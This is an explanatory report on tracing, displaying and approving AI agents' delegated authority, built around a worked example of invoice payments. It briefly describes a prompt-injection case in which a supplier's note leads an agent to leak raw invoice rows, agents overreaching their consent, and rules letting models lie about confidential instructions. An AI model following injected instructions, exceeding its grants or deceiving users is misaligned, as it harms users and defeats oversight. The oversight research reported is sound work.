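The cut-offs are also a design judgement. Almost every bank transfer is hard to reverse, so Maria would soon stop reading a warning that appeared on each one. A company might show the warning only for payments above a certain amount or to a new supplier, and leave the recall information in the second layer for the rest. The line about the payment agent could disappear once Maria has confirmed that the assistant may use that agent. Lines about missing, expired or exceeded authority should stay until someone has dealt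 with the problem, and should remain in the record after that.

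## Linking an action back to its authority

Maria can follow the eight events behind her £1,840 payment by reading down a list. After a busy month, her company might have thousands of entries from several agents, with a payment hundreds of rows away from the grant that authorised it. She would then need links between the entries to trace the payment back to its grant.

### Links in both directions

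The entry for an action should link to the agent that acted (including which running copy), the grant it used, whoever gave that grant, and the event that supports the entry, such as the bank's confirmation. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, similarly requires attribution data on every entry in a trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of a broken link, in which a log records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that passed it the task.

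Each entry needs a permanent identifier that nobody reuses. A link from the payment to the supplier list should open version 31, not today's list.

A link must also lead to the grant that the system actually applied. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a fault in a business AI platform. When the platform failed to restrict a user's session to one workspace, it continued under a login with wider access and gave no warning. A display based on the intended permission would have linked the user's later actions to the wrong authority.

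When the company stores Maria's grant on Monday, nobody has made a payment under it, so the entry can't link forward to any. Software has to find the payments later by looking for every entry that cites the grant, then every entry that cites those, and so on.

This makes missing links harder to notice. If a payment's entry cites no grant, someone tracing the payment back will see that the link is missing, but someone searching forward from the grant won't find the payment. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which a checker can recover the whole chain. If a checker could do so for 188 of 200 payments, a forward search should display a warning to Maria that the other 12 have incomplete chains and may belong in her results.

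### Two searches in Maria's record

To answer "who allowed this payment?", the software starts at the payment and follows the links back:

1. The payment, A1, cites the payment agent's grant, G2, and the payment system's check, C1.
2. C1 shows that a rule allowed the £1,840 and that nobody approved it individually.
3. G2 shows that the assistant gave the payment agent its £2,000 limit, and cites Maria's grant, G1.
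4. G1 shows that Maria gave the assistant its £5,000 limit, and cites her instruction, I1.

The answer could read: "You allowed payments like this on Monday. Your assistant passed the permission to a payment agent, and a rule allowed this payment." Naming only Maria would suggest that she had approved the invoice.

To answer "what else was done under this grant?", the software starts at G1 and works forward. Suppose the agents had done more by Thursday morning:

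```
G1  Maria -> assistant, up to £5,000 per invoice
|-- G2  assistant -> payment agent, up to £2,000 per invoice
|   |-- A1  Wed 11:15   £1,840   completed
|   |-- C2  Wed 14:30   £2,400   refused: over the limit
|   `-- A4  Thu 09:31   £760     sent, no bank confirmation yet
|-- G3  assistant -> payment agent, up to £2,500 per invoice
|   `-- A2  Wed 14:33   £2,400   completed
`-- A3  Thu 09:20       £4,300   completed, by the assistant itself
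```

If Maria searched from G2, she would find two payments totalling £2,600. If she searched from G1, she would find four totalling £9,300, each within its limit. The tree also shows that the assistant raised the payment agent's limit within three minutes of a refusal. Her grant allowed this, but she might still want to ask why.

Sometimes the search has to go beyond the payments. Tallam argues that when someone discovers an unauthorised access, the system must be able to identify every result derived from it. Likewise, if invoice 2207 turned out to be forged, Maria would need to find the payment and any spending report or cash forecast that included it.

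### Paths, trees, graphs and timelines

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes logs, which show what happened, from graphs, which show what depended on what. A display of authority can take at least four forms:

| Display | Question it answers well | When agents work in parallel | When agents merge results | When an agent reuses an old grant |
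|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line path | Who allowed this action? | Shows one branch and hides the rest | Has room for only one source | Looks the same as for a new grant, unless it includes dates |
| Tree | What else was done under this grant? | Shows each branch separately | Must repeat the merged result or drop a link | Puts old and new actions side by side, so needs dates |
| Graph | What did this action depend on? | Shows every branch, but soon gets crowded | Shows every source | Shows the link, but not the grant's age unless labelled |
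| Timeline | What happened when, and was the grant in force? | Mixes unrelated entries | Shows the order, but not which results an agent combined | Can show that the grant had ended, but may place it far from the action |

Merged results are the hardest case. Suppose Maria's colleague Tom authorised a purchasing agent to confirm deliveries, and the payment agent uses both that agent's confirmation and the assistant's reading of the invoice. The payment depends on work done under two people's grants, and only the graph can show this without repeating anything. But the graph needs different marks for passing on authority and passing on information. Tom's agent supplied only information, so a plain line from Tom to the payment would wrongly suggest that he had authorised it.

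Some grants also come from more than one person. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which treats delegations as relations in a graph, includes grants that are valid only if a set number of people agree, such as two out of three directors. A one-line path that named only one director would leave out the second approval the grant needed.

Software can also build such graphs from ordinary logs, but it may get the links wrong. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs dependencies from time-ordered logs, and reports that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for testing the result. *Graph of Trace* (2026), which displays scientific agents' work, reports that 87 of 92 links were accurate across five test cases. Five wrong links might be tolerable in an overview of an experiment, but a single wrong link could name the wrong person as having authorised a payment. Systems should therefore record links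 to grants when the agent acts, and displays should mark any link inferred afterwards.

### How one product displays a chain

Shark's *Delegation Chains*, part of the documentation for an identity-management product, describes a page that lists one-line paths such as "user → user-proxy → email-svc". Opening a path shows the handovers in order, with their log entries. Each agent also has a tab with a small graph, which shows the agents that delegated to it at the top and those it delegated to at the bottom. Each link is labelled with the time and scope.

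The page would help more with Maria's first question than her second. It groups events by the person at the start of the chain, not by grant, so actions under two of her grants could appear in the same group. It also loads at most 50 token exchanges and 50 credential retrievals, so a long list could be incomplete.

Shark's *Audit Log* describes a panel that shows the path behind a single event. The agents in the path are clickable but the person at the start isn't, so a reader can trace the action to a name but not to a grant of authority. Below the path is a line with a tick, such as "permitted by policy: triage-agent → knowledge-agent". If the log contains no such policy, the software hides the line according to one passage of the documentation, but builds it from the agents' names according to another. A tick on a line built from names would show only that a handover took place, not that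 any rule permitted it.

### Where to put the control for withdrawing authority

Neither of these displays, as documented, includes a control for withdrawing a grant. That control belongs on the grant's page, next to the results of the forward search, where Maria can see what she would be stopping. If it were beside a payment, she might expect it to cancel that payment.

| Maria withdraws | What stops | What continues |
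|---|---|---|
| G2 | New payments under the £2,000 limit | Payments under G3, and payments by the assistant itself |
| G1 | All new payments by either agent on Maria's authority | Payments already with the bank, and work on other people's authority |

The second row follows the rule in *SARC* that a withdrawal at any level cuts off the authority below it. But an agent may also have authority from elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If Tom had also authorised the payment agent, it could go on paying his invoices, so "Stop payments under my permission" would be a more accurate button label than "Stop the payment agent".

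The faster an agent works, the more it can do with a credential it still holds after its authority is withdrawn. If it makes *v* payments a minute and the credential stays valid for another *T* minutes, it could make up to *v* × *T* more payments. At four payments a minute, a credential that lasts another 15 minutes allows up to 60. Tallam cites work by Parakhin (2026) that limits the number of uses instead, for example to ten payments, however fast the agent works.

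The display should read "withdrawal requested" until every system that accepts the grant has confirmed the change. In the platform that Tallam describes, one service reported success when a user entered a workspace, even though the step that should have restricted the user's access had failed.

### Following long runs in the Atlas study

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people make sense of work that an agent did while they were away. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for periods ranging from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 struggled to work out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another had built a graph to check each task against the specification it came from, much as a checker would compare a payment with its grant.

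The Atlas interface arranges a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Its branches show what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. Users can go from a result to the decision that produced it and back. They can also view the same results in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own topics, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat and a file viewer. The runs contained an average of 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and findings. Participants rated Atlas higher for showing what the agent had decided (a median of 6.0 against 3.8) and rated their workload lower with it (a median of 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale). Both workspaces contained the full transcript, including the options the agent had ruled out, but participants struggled to find those options in the chat. Three participants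 preferred the standard workspace for keeping track of where they were.

Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but learned from the tree that the agent had never obtained the right data. Most stayed in the chat and didn't discover the other views on their own. One complained about having to remember how to get back after following a link.

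The evaluation measured how well people felt they understood a run, but not whether they understood it correctly. It used mostly single agents doing scientific research, and Suh and colleagues warn that the tree may become hard to read when many agents work in parallel. For Maria, the most useful idea may be to keep rejected options visible. A tree of her grant would then show refused payments, which a list of completed payments would omit.

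### Can people read provenance graphs?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can read a display of a delegation chain. Despite its title, *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) examined how much of a video-summarising task 56 people would hand to an AI system. The closest evidence concerns graphs that show where data came from.

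Bachour, Wetzel and colleagues (2015), in *Provenance for the People*, tested graphs in the W3C's PROV format through an online game. Players looked for contradictions in a record, such as a car registration number that differed between a traffic offence and the resulting charge. They completed about 13,000 tasks, averaging 1 minute 46 seconds each, and got 96.6% right. Most of those who answered a questionnaire had never heard of provenance. But the graphs were small (the traffic example had four boxes) and many players quit early, so the results may make the format look easier to use than it is.

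Players complained most often about the arrows. PROV arrows point from a thing to whatever influenced it, and so back in time, but players expected them to point forward. Many ignored the arrowheads, which did little harm because the game seldom required them. In a delegation chain, however, the arrowhead shows who gave authority to whom. Labelling the link "gave permission to" would mean readers need not rely on the arrowhead.

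*Evaluation of Filesystem Provenance Visualization Tools* (Borkin, Yeh and colleagues, 2013) used much larger graphs, which showed how programs and files on a computer had affected each other. The 27 participants were IT staff, scientists and provenance specialists. Each used both a conventional diagram of boxes and lines and a new circular display. On graphs of 42 to 346 items, 83% of answers were correct with the conventional diagram and 81% with the circular display. On graphs of 1,192 to 5,480 items, accuracy fell to 50% with the conventional diagram and 65% with the circular display.

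Participants were more accurate and almost twice as fast when the tools grouped items into bursts of activity over time instead of by the program responsible. Some got lost in the layers of groups or forgot where they had seen something in the large diagram.

These studies suggest keeping each graph small and grouping long histories by time. For Maria, the software could show only the entries connected to one payment, or combine Wednesday's payments into a group she can open. Neither study involved checking whether an action was authorised, so this is an inference from a different task.

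### Chains too long to audit

Good links don't help much if Maria can't judge what they lead to. Suppose a supplier's bank is in Japan. The payment agent passes the job to a currency broker's agent, which passes it to an agent at a local bank. The bank's agent then uses another company's agent to screen for fraud. Maria could open every link and still not know whether the screening company was any good.

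Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero acknowledge in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that expecting a user to audit such distant agents may be neither feasible nor reasonable. They propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. If the currency broker accepted liability, Maria would need to check the chain only as far as the broker. The later handovers would remain on record for an investigator.

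The proposal is conceptual, and both choices have weaknesses. Software has no money, so the broker's company would have to accept the liability, and its promise is worth little if it can't pay. Compensation doesn't retroactively authorise a payment or undo a leak of private data. A supplier outside the contract might have no claim against the broker.

Going back to Maria for authority can bring back the original problem. If she can't assess the screening company, her approval adds little beyond making her responsible for the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is there mainly to take the blame. Asking also takes time, and if the request arrives on Friday night, the supplier may have to wait until Monday to be paid.

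It is also not obvious where to put the stops. *Overlaying Governance* allows a fixed limit on the number of onward handovers, which software can enforce easily. But four handovers within Maria's company may carry less risk than one to a stranger. Stopping at the first handover to another organisation, or just before an irreversible step, would match the risk more closely than counting handovers.

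## Protecting private and confidential details

The links that let Maria trace a payment also let anyone else with access learn a lot about her and her company. Her grant contains her name and spending limit, and the sign-in record linked to it may include her location. The delegation chain shows which colleagues and outside firms she works with. An invoice from a clinic could reveal a colleague's illness, and one from a law firm that specialises in takeovers could reveal a business plan. The record may also contain the company's confidential instructions.

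Media provenance records can already expose private details. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that cameras and editing tools that use the C2PA standard can automatically attach a precise location and details about the creator. The standard lets people redact only some kinds of information. According to C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

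Agents can also pass on details that nobody told them to share. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, discusses an example from OpenAI's rules for its models. A user asks for chicken pad Thai, and the agent finds a peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. OpenAI wants the agent to ask before adding a note for the restaurant, and considers it a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to disclose it without asking. If the agent's log later includes the allergy as the reason for the pause, everyone who can open the log will also learn about it.

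### Four ways to release less

**Role-based views.** The company stores the whole record, and its software shows each role only certain fields. This is easy to set up and change, but outsiders can verify little. A supplier that sees "authorised by the company" has to trust the company's server. A signature on the full grant wouldn't help, because the supplier would need the hidden fields to check it.

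**Different pseudonyms for different recipients.** The company can show the bank one identifier for Maria and the supplier another. Software can compute each one from a secret key *k*:

pseudonym = HMAC(*k*, Maria ‖ recipient)

HMAC is a standard way of computing a hash that depends on a key, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The bank always receives the same pseudonym for Maria, so it can tell that the same person authorised two payments without learning who that person is. The company holds the key and can work out who a pseudonym refers to. The bank and the supplier can't match their pseudonyms for Maria, but they could still match the payment, since both have a record of £1,840 sent on Wednesday at 11:15.

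*AAC Construction Specification* (Hasbini, 2026) surveys several methods for disclosing the fields of a record separately, including SD-JWT, an internet standard from November 2025. With SD-JWT, the issuer adds a random value to each field, hashes the two together, and signs the list of hashes. To disclose the end time of a grant, the company sends the supplier that field and its random value. The supplier recomputes the hash, finds it in the signed list, and checks the signature. It then knows that the issuer signed that end time, but learns nothing about the other fields.

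The random value is essential. Without it, the supplier could hash £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and so on until one matched the hidden limit.

With SD-JWT, recipients who each get a copy of the same signed list can tell that their copies belong together. BBS signatures, which were still a draft in January 2026, avoid this by letting the holder give each recipient a fresh proof that nobody can link to the others.

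A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The payment agent could prove that £1,840 was within its limit without disclosing the limit.

Hasbini proposes splitting a grant into a sealed body, which the checker never sees, and a public envelope. The envelope contains a hash of the body, signatures, a timestamp and evidence that a public log includes the grant. Before acting, the agent computes a proof that the hidden grant covers the action, is in force, and stays within the user's original grant. The proof also accounts for withdrawals and any stated restrictions. The checker verifies the proof and the signatures, then applies its own rules.

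In Hasbini's worked example, an agent forwards an urgent email for a compliance officer. The proof is about 142 kilobytes and takes about 0.81 seconds to create and 50 milliseconds to check. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a working deployment. The example restrictions cover confidential messages and permitted destinations, so a spending limit would need its own type of restriction.

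The design also has two gaps that matter for Maria. The envelope refers to her public key, so recipients could link all the grants she signs with that key. The sealed body, as Hasbini lists it, contains no random value, so someone who knew every field except the limit could test guesses at the limit against the public hash.

Even a perfect proof reveals to the supplier that the limit is at least £1,840. If the supplier's agent could ask whether a payment of any size would be authorised, it could halve the remaining range of possible limits with each question. Finding a limit between £1 and £10,000 to the nearest pound would take at most 14 questions, since log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. The payment agent should therefore give such proofs only for real invoices, and the company should watch for repeated failures.

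### What the supplier, the bank and the auditor should see

For Maria's payment, a reasonable division would be:

| Detail | Supplier | Bank | Employer's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, date and invoice number | Amount, payee and reference | The same details for every payment |
| Person who authorised it | "Authorised by the company" | A pseudonym, or Maria's name if the bank must identify her | A pseudonym, with the name available on a recorded request |
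| Agent | That an AI agent acted | The payment agent, its running copy and its credential | Both agents and their versions |
| Limits | Proof that the payment was within them | The same proof, or the £2,000 limit if the bank enforces it | Both limits, with their dates |
| Invoice | Its own invoice | Only what the payment requires | The full invoice, without unrelated personal details |
| Company's instructions to the agent | A note that they may exist | The same note | The full text in force at the time |

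The supplier can dispute the payment without knowing Maria's name, because the company is responsible for it.

The pseudonym the auditor sees for each person has to stay the same throughout the audit, so that the auditor can test whether one person both added a supplier to the approved list and authorised payments to it, which is a common sign of fraud. In a finance team of four, though, the auditor will probably guess who is who.

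Agents also handle these details themselves. OpenAI (2025) tells its models that before they send sensitive data to a tool, they should consider how sensitive the data is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, what side effects the call may have, and whether the user agreed to it. If the tool accepts labels for sensitivity and source, the model should pass them on. Maria's limit would likewise need to be sent with a label such as "auditor only", or the next system might display the limit to everyone.

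### Instructions that a business keeps confidential

A business that deploys an agent usually gives it standing instructions that users don't see. Maria's company might tell the assistant to first pay the suppliers that offer a discount, and to pay the rest on the last permitted day. A supplier waiting for its money might ask the assistant why it hasn't been paid.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, tells models to keep the text of confidential instructions private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that such instructions exist. It compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and can answer questions from it but shouldn't hand it over. Users can still learn what the model can do. In one example, a shop's assistant won't reveal its instructions but tells a customer that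 only staff in the store can approve refunds.

Under the same rules, a model should refuse to answer rather than lie. It must never lie to protect instructions it merely assumes are confidential. If instructions are explicitly marked confidential, it may lie only as a last resort, because a refusal can reveal the secret. Someone could guess the text one word at a time and note which guess the model refuses to discuss. A business can also tell the model to conceal its identity. In another example, a chatbot follows an instruction to claim it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4.

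The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets Claude decline to share its instructions or to name the model behind a product. But Claude shouldn't actively deny being Claude, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

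OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists new guidance on using context with respect for privacy, but mentions no change to the rules on confidential instructions. thezvi found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. The detailed wording may still have changed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully follow the revised document.

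There are good reasons to keep some instructions secret. OpenAI points out that detailed rules against revealing dangerous information may contain that information. A fraudster who knew that the assistant examined invoices above £4,900 would send one for £4,899. A competitor could also quickly copy instructions that a company may have spent months writing.

The argument against secrecy is that people can't challenge treatment they don't know about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question unfairness. OpenAI says this about its own published rules, but it applies equally to a supplier at the back of the payment queue. Secrecy can also mislead users. Maria may think the assistant recommends the cheapest supplier when a hidden instruction favours a business partner. OpenAI tells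 models not to apply instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked confidential, and a business with something to hide is likely to mark its instructions that way.

The case for keeping an instruction's exact wording and thresholds secret is much stronger than the case for hiding its effect on other people. The company could keep the full text private and still tell suppliers that it pays discounted invoices first. A display should also rely on software outside the agent, not the agent itself, to report whether the agent has confidential instructions, since its developer may permit it to withhold the answer or even lie.

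Hasbini's sealed grant, like Nelson's delegation receipt, includes a hash of the instructions, so an auditor with access to the text can check that the text is the right version. The supplier can use the proof to verify that the agent's instructions match the hash, but not that they are fair.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act applies its main logging and oversight duties only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays approved invoices probably isn't high-risk. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, and the businesses that supply and use it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must explain to customers how to interpret its output.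 Businesses that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under a separate transparency duty, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty could apply if Maria's assistant emails someone in the supplier's accounts department. It doesn't clearly cover a payment that simply arrives in the supplier's account, so the note that an AI agent acted goes beyond what the Act plainly requires.

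Under the timetable adopted in 2024, this transparency duty and the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment applied from 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products had until 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Whether those duties bind a company in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal, so the company should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

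The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers far more of Maria's record. Its data minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The GDPR still covers Maria's data if the company replaces her name with a pseudonym, because the company can still connect the data to her.

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month of asking. Maria could ask her employer for the entries about her. A self-employed supplier could ask too, but a supplier that is a company has no such right. The employer may withhold details that would harm other people's rights or expose trade secrets, though that doesn't justify refusing everything. It might remove a colleague's name or the text of a fraud check and disclose the rest.

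If Maria's company is British, the UK GDPR imposes broadly similar duties. The AI Act can still apply to a company outside the EU, for instance if people in the EU use its system's output.

### Keeping records long enough, and deleting them

An investigator may need Maria's grant years after the payment, perhaps because a fraud stayed hidden or a dispute went to court. Under the GDPR, however, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of processing it requires, and people can ask for their data to be erased. There are exceptions for data that the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, but not for data that might just be useful one day.

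A single retention period for the whole record would be too long for some fields and too short for others. Tax rules may require the company to keep the invoice for several years. The location Maria signed in from might help detect a stolen account for a few weeks, but there is little reason to keep it after that. The company can set a period for each field and pause deletion of entries involved in a dispute.

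Deletion can also damage the evidence, because removing a field from a signed entry makes the signature fail. One solution is to store the personal details separately and sign an entry that contains only a hash of each detail combined with a random value. When the period ends, the company deletes the detail and its random value. The signature remains valid, and nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash. This is particularly important for a public log like the one in Hasbini's design, where entries are meant to be permanent.

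The company also has to delete backups and the copies it sent to others. After that, nobody can recover the information, even if it is needed later. If the company deleted Maria's identity, an auditor could confirm that someone had authorised the payment but could no longer question that person.

### When privacy protects the wrong person

Suppose a director tells an agent to pay a relative's firm and marks the instruction confidential. The supplier sees "authorised by the company", the bank sees a pseudonym, and Maria sees nothing. Each restriction has a sensible purpose, but together they hide who is responsible. Bucci and Lu argue that it must be possible to reconstruct the delegation chain after an action, partly to identify the principals whose decisions enabled it.

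The company can reduce this risk by sealing details instead of leaving them out. A sealed field stays in the record, encrypted, alongside a signed hash. Named custodians hold the keys. They should not report to the people whose actions the fields describe, so the director's assistant would be a poor choice. For sensitive fields, the company could require two custodians to agree before opening them, one of them from outside the company. Each time a field is opened, a new entry should record the custodian's name, the reason and the time.

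A visible mark should appear wherever the company withholds something. The supplier might see:

```
Authorised by: an employee of the company
    The company has withheld this person's name.
    Reason: you do not need it to confirm the payment.
    Custodian: head of internal audit
    To request it, quote reference 2207-A1.
```

A mark like this conflicts with OpenAI's rule that a model should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The company can avoid this conflict by showing the same line on every agent's record, whether or not the agent has confidential instructions: "This agent may have confidential instructions. The head of internal audit can check them." Because the line never varies, it reveals nothing about a particular agent. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to refusals, since a refusal reveals nothing if the model would have refused in either case.

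These measures still depend on people. Custodians can collude with the director, refuse a fair request or take months to answer it. If they lose the keys, nobody can read the evidence, and anyone who steals the keys can open every sealed field. The supplier may have no legal right to make a custodian act, and a custodian who opens a field may find its contents were false from the start.

Checkers may also misread the marks. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can count against a piece of media, and Maria's supplier might treat a withheld name as a sign of fraud. If the marks appear on every payment, the supplier may stop noticing them, including the one showing that the director's name was withheld. If the director gave the order by phone and nobody recorded it, there is no field to seal or mark.

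## Asking for approval with authority and history in view

An *approval request* is a screen where a person allows or refuses an action that an agent has proposed. Unlike an order given by phone, an approval on a screen leaves a record, but the record is of little use if the screen left out information that mattered to the decision. The approver grants authority for that one action, once. When an invoice exceeds Maria's limit, her director's approval supplies the authority that her own grant lacks.

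### What the request should show

Hossain and colleagues object that approval requests usually show only the agent's next step. In their example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

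The same thing can happen without an attacker. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that is allowed to read customer records in one system and write to a marketing system. If the agent moves customers' data from the first to the second, it uses the data in a way nobody agreed to, even though someone authorised each permission.

Hossain and colleagues therefore propose that an approval request should show the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. The request should link each claim about the effect to the events that support it and mark any missing evidence.

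Suppose Maria's assistant may update the supplier list as well as pay approved suppliers, and an invoice for £6,000 arrives. Her director might see:

```
Approve this payment?                              Thu 3 Dec, 10:40

What Maria asked for
    "Pay our approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an invoice, until Friday."

What the payment agent will do
    Pay £6,000 for invoice 2219, to the supplier's account ending 4471

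What happened earlier
    E1  Tue 15:20   The assistant read an email with a new account number
    E2  Tue 15:21   The assistant put that number in the supplier list

Combined effect
    £6,000, which is £1,000 above Maria's limit, would go to an account
    number that came from an email. There is no record that anyone
    checked the number with the supplier.

[Approve this payment once]        [Refuse this payment]
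[Stop all work on this invoice]    [Ask Maria]

Approval lapses at 10:55, or if any detail of the payment changes.
```

A bare request to pay £6,000 to an approved supplier would have left out the most important fact, where the account number came from. The actual request doesn't include a claim of fraud, because the supplier may have changed banks. It includes two ways to refuse because Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

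### One approval for one exact action

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still proves who approved the original order, but the employee never agreed to the new one. Tsipursky argues that a material change should cancel the approval and require a new decision.

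Software can enforce this with a hash. When the director approves, the payment system computes a hash of the payee, account number, amount and invoice, and stores it with the approval. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the payment it is about to make. It pays only if the two hashes match and the approval hasn't expired or been used before.

The hash must cover contents as well as names. If an agent rewrites report.csv after the user approves sending it, the request still reads "send report.csv to the auditor". Likewise, "pay the supplier" stays the same if someone edits the account number in the supplier list. But a strict comparison would also cancel the approval if someone corrected a typing error in the payment reference. The company can leave harmless fields out of the hash, though someone has to decide beforehand which fields those are.

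An approval also needs a time limit. Tsipursky suggests that permission for a narrow action might last five minutes, so it doesn't cover a later payment in the same login session. The access-request system described by Biometric Update accepts each confirmation only once. If the system saves the request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A payment system that worked this way could let an agent retry without paying the supplier twice.

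### What 80 people did with four displays

Hossain and colleagues tested their proposed display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, in their November 2026 approval experiment. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke the user's restriction. The 960 decisions concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

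| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | Also the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
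| Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, with related events linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When people saw the log instead of the bare prompt, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 22.5 percentage points, while approvals of harmless ones fell by only 4.2. People with the log were therefore better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse.

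The effect of better organisation is less certain. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how those facts were arranged. The rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger after adjusting for differences between participants, scenarios and tasks, but the 95% interval included zero.

The intervals for the adjusted differences in comprehension (5.1 points higher with the ledger) and harmless approvals (1.7 points lower) also included zero. Decisions were about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excluded zero. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

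The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too brief when data passes through several intermediate files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation but haven't tested either. Workflow length alone may not be the obstacle, since in 12-step workflows people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups of requests are small and overlap, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

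Participants saw correct statements of the combined effect, but a working product would depend on software to produce them. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. General warnings about risky actions were a poor substitute for the user's own restriction. Without access to that restriction, the monitor found only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had access, and its false alarms rose to 15.

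A confident but wrong summary could mislead the person it is meant to help, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice one. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and the director might read less carefully if only one in several hundred was.

### Why rules written in advance blocked less

If people tire of approval requests, one remedy is to let them decide some questions beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, covering email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that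 the user was travelling.

| Design | Who decided | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The person decided on all 18 actions | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all the overreach, to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User-written rules | The person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s, including setup |

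After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with an interval of 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. "Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option. The 35 people with rules faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

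That is an approval rate of 66.8%, compared with 40.3% for the same actions under per-action approval. Part of the gap could arise because people who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about those actions. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60.4% of the overreach went ahead even when every automatic block is counted as a refusal. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the worst cases, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

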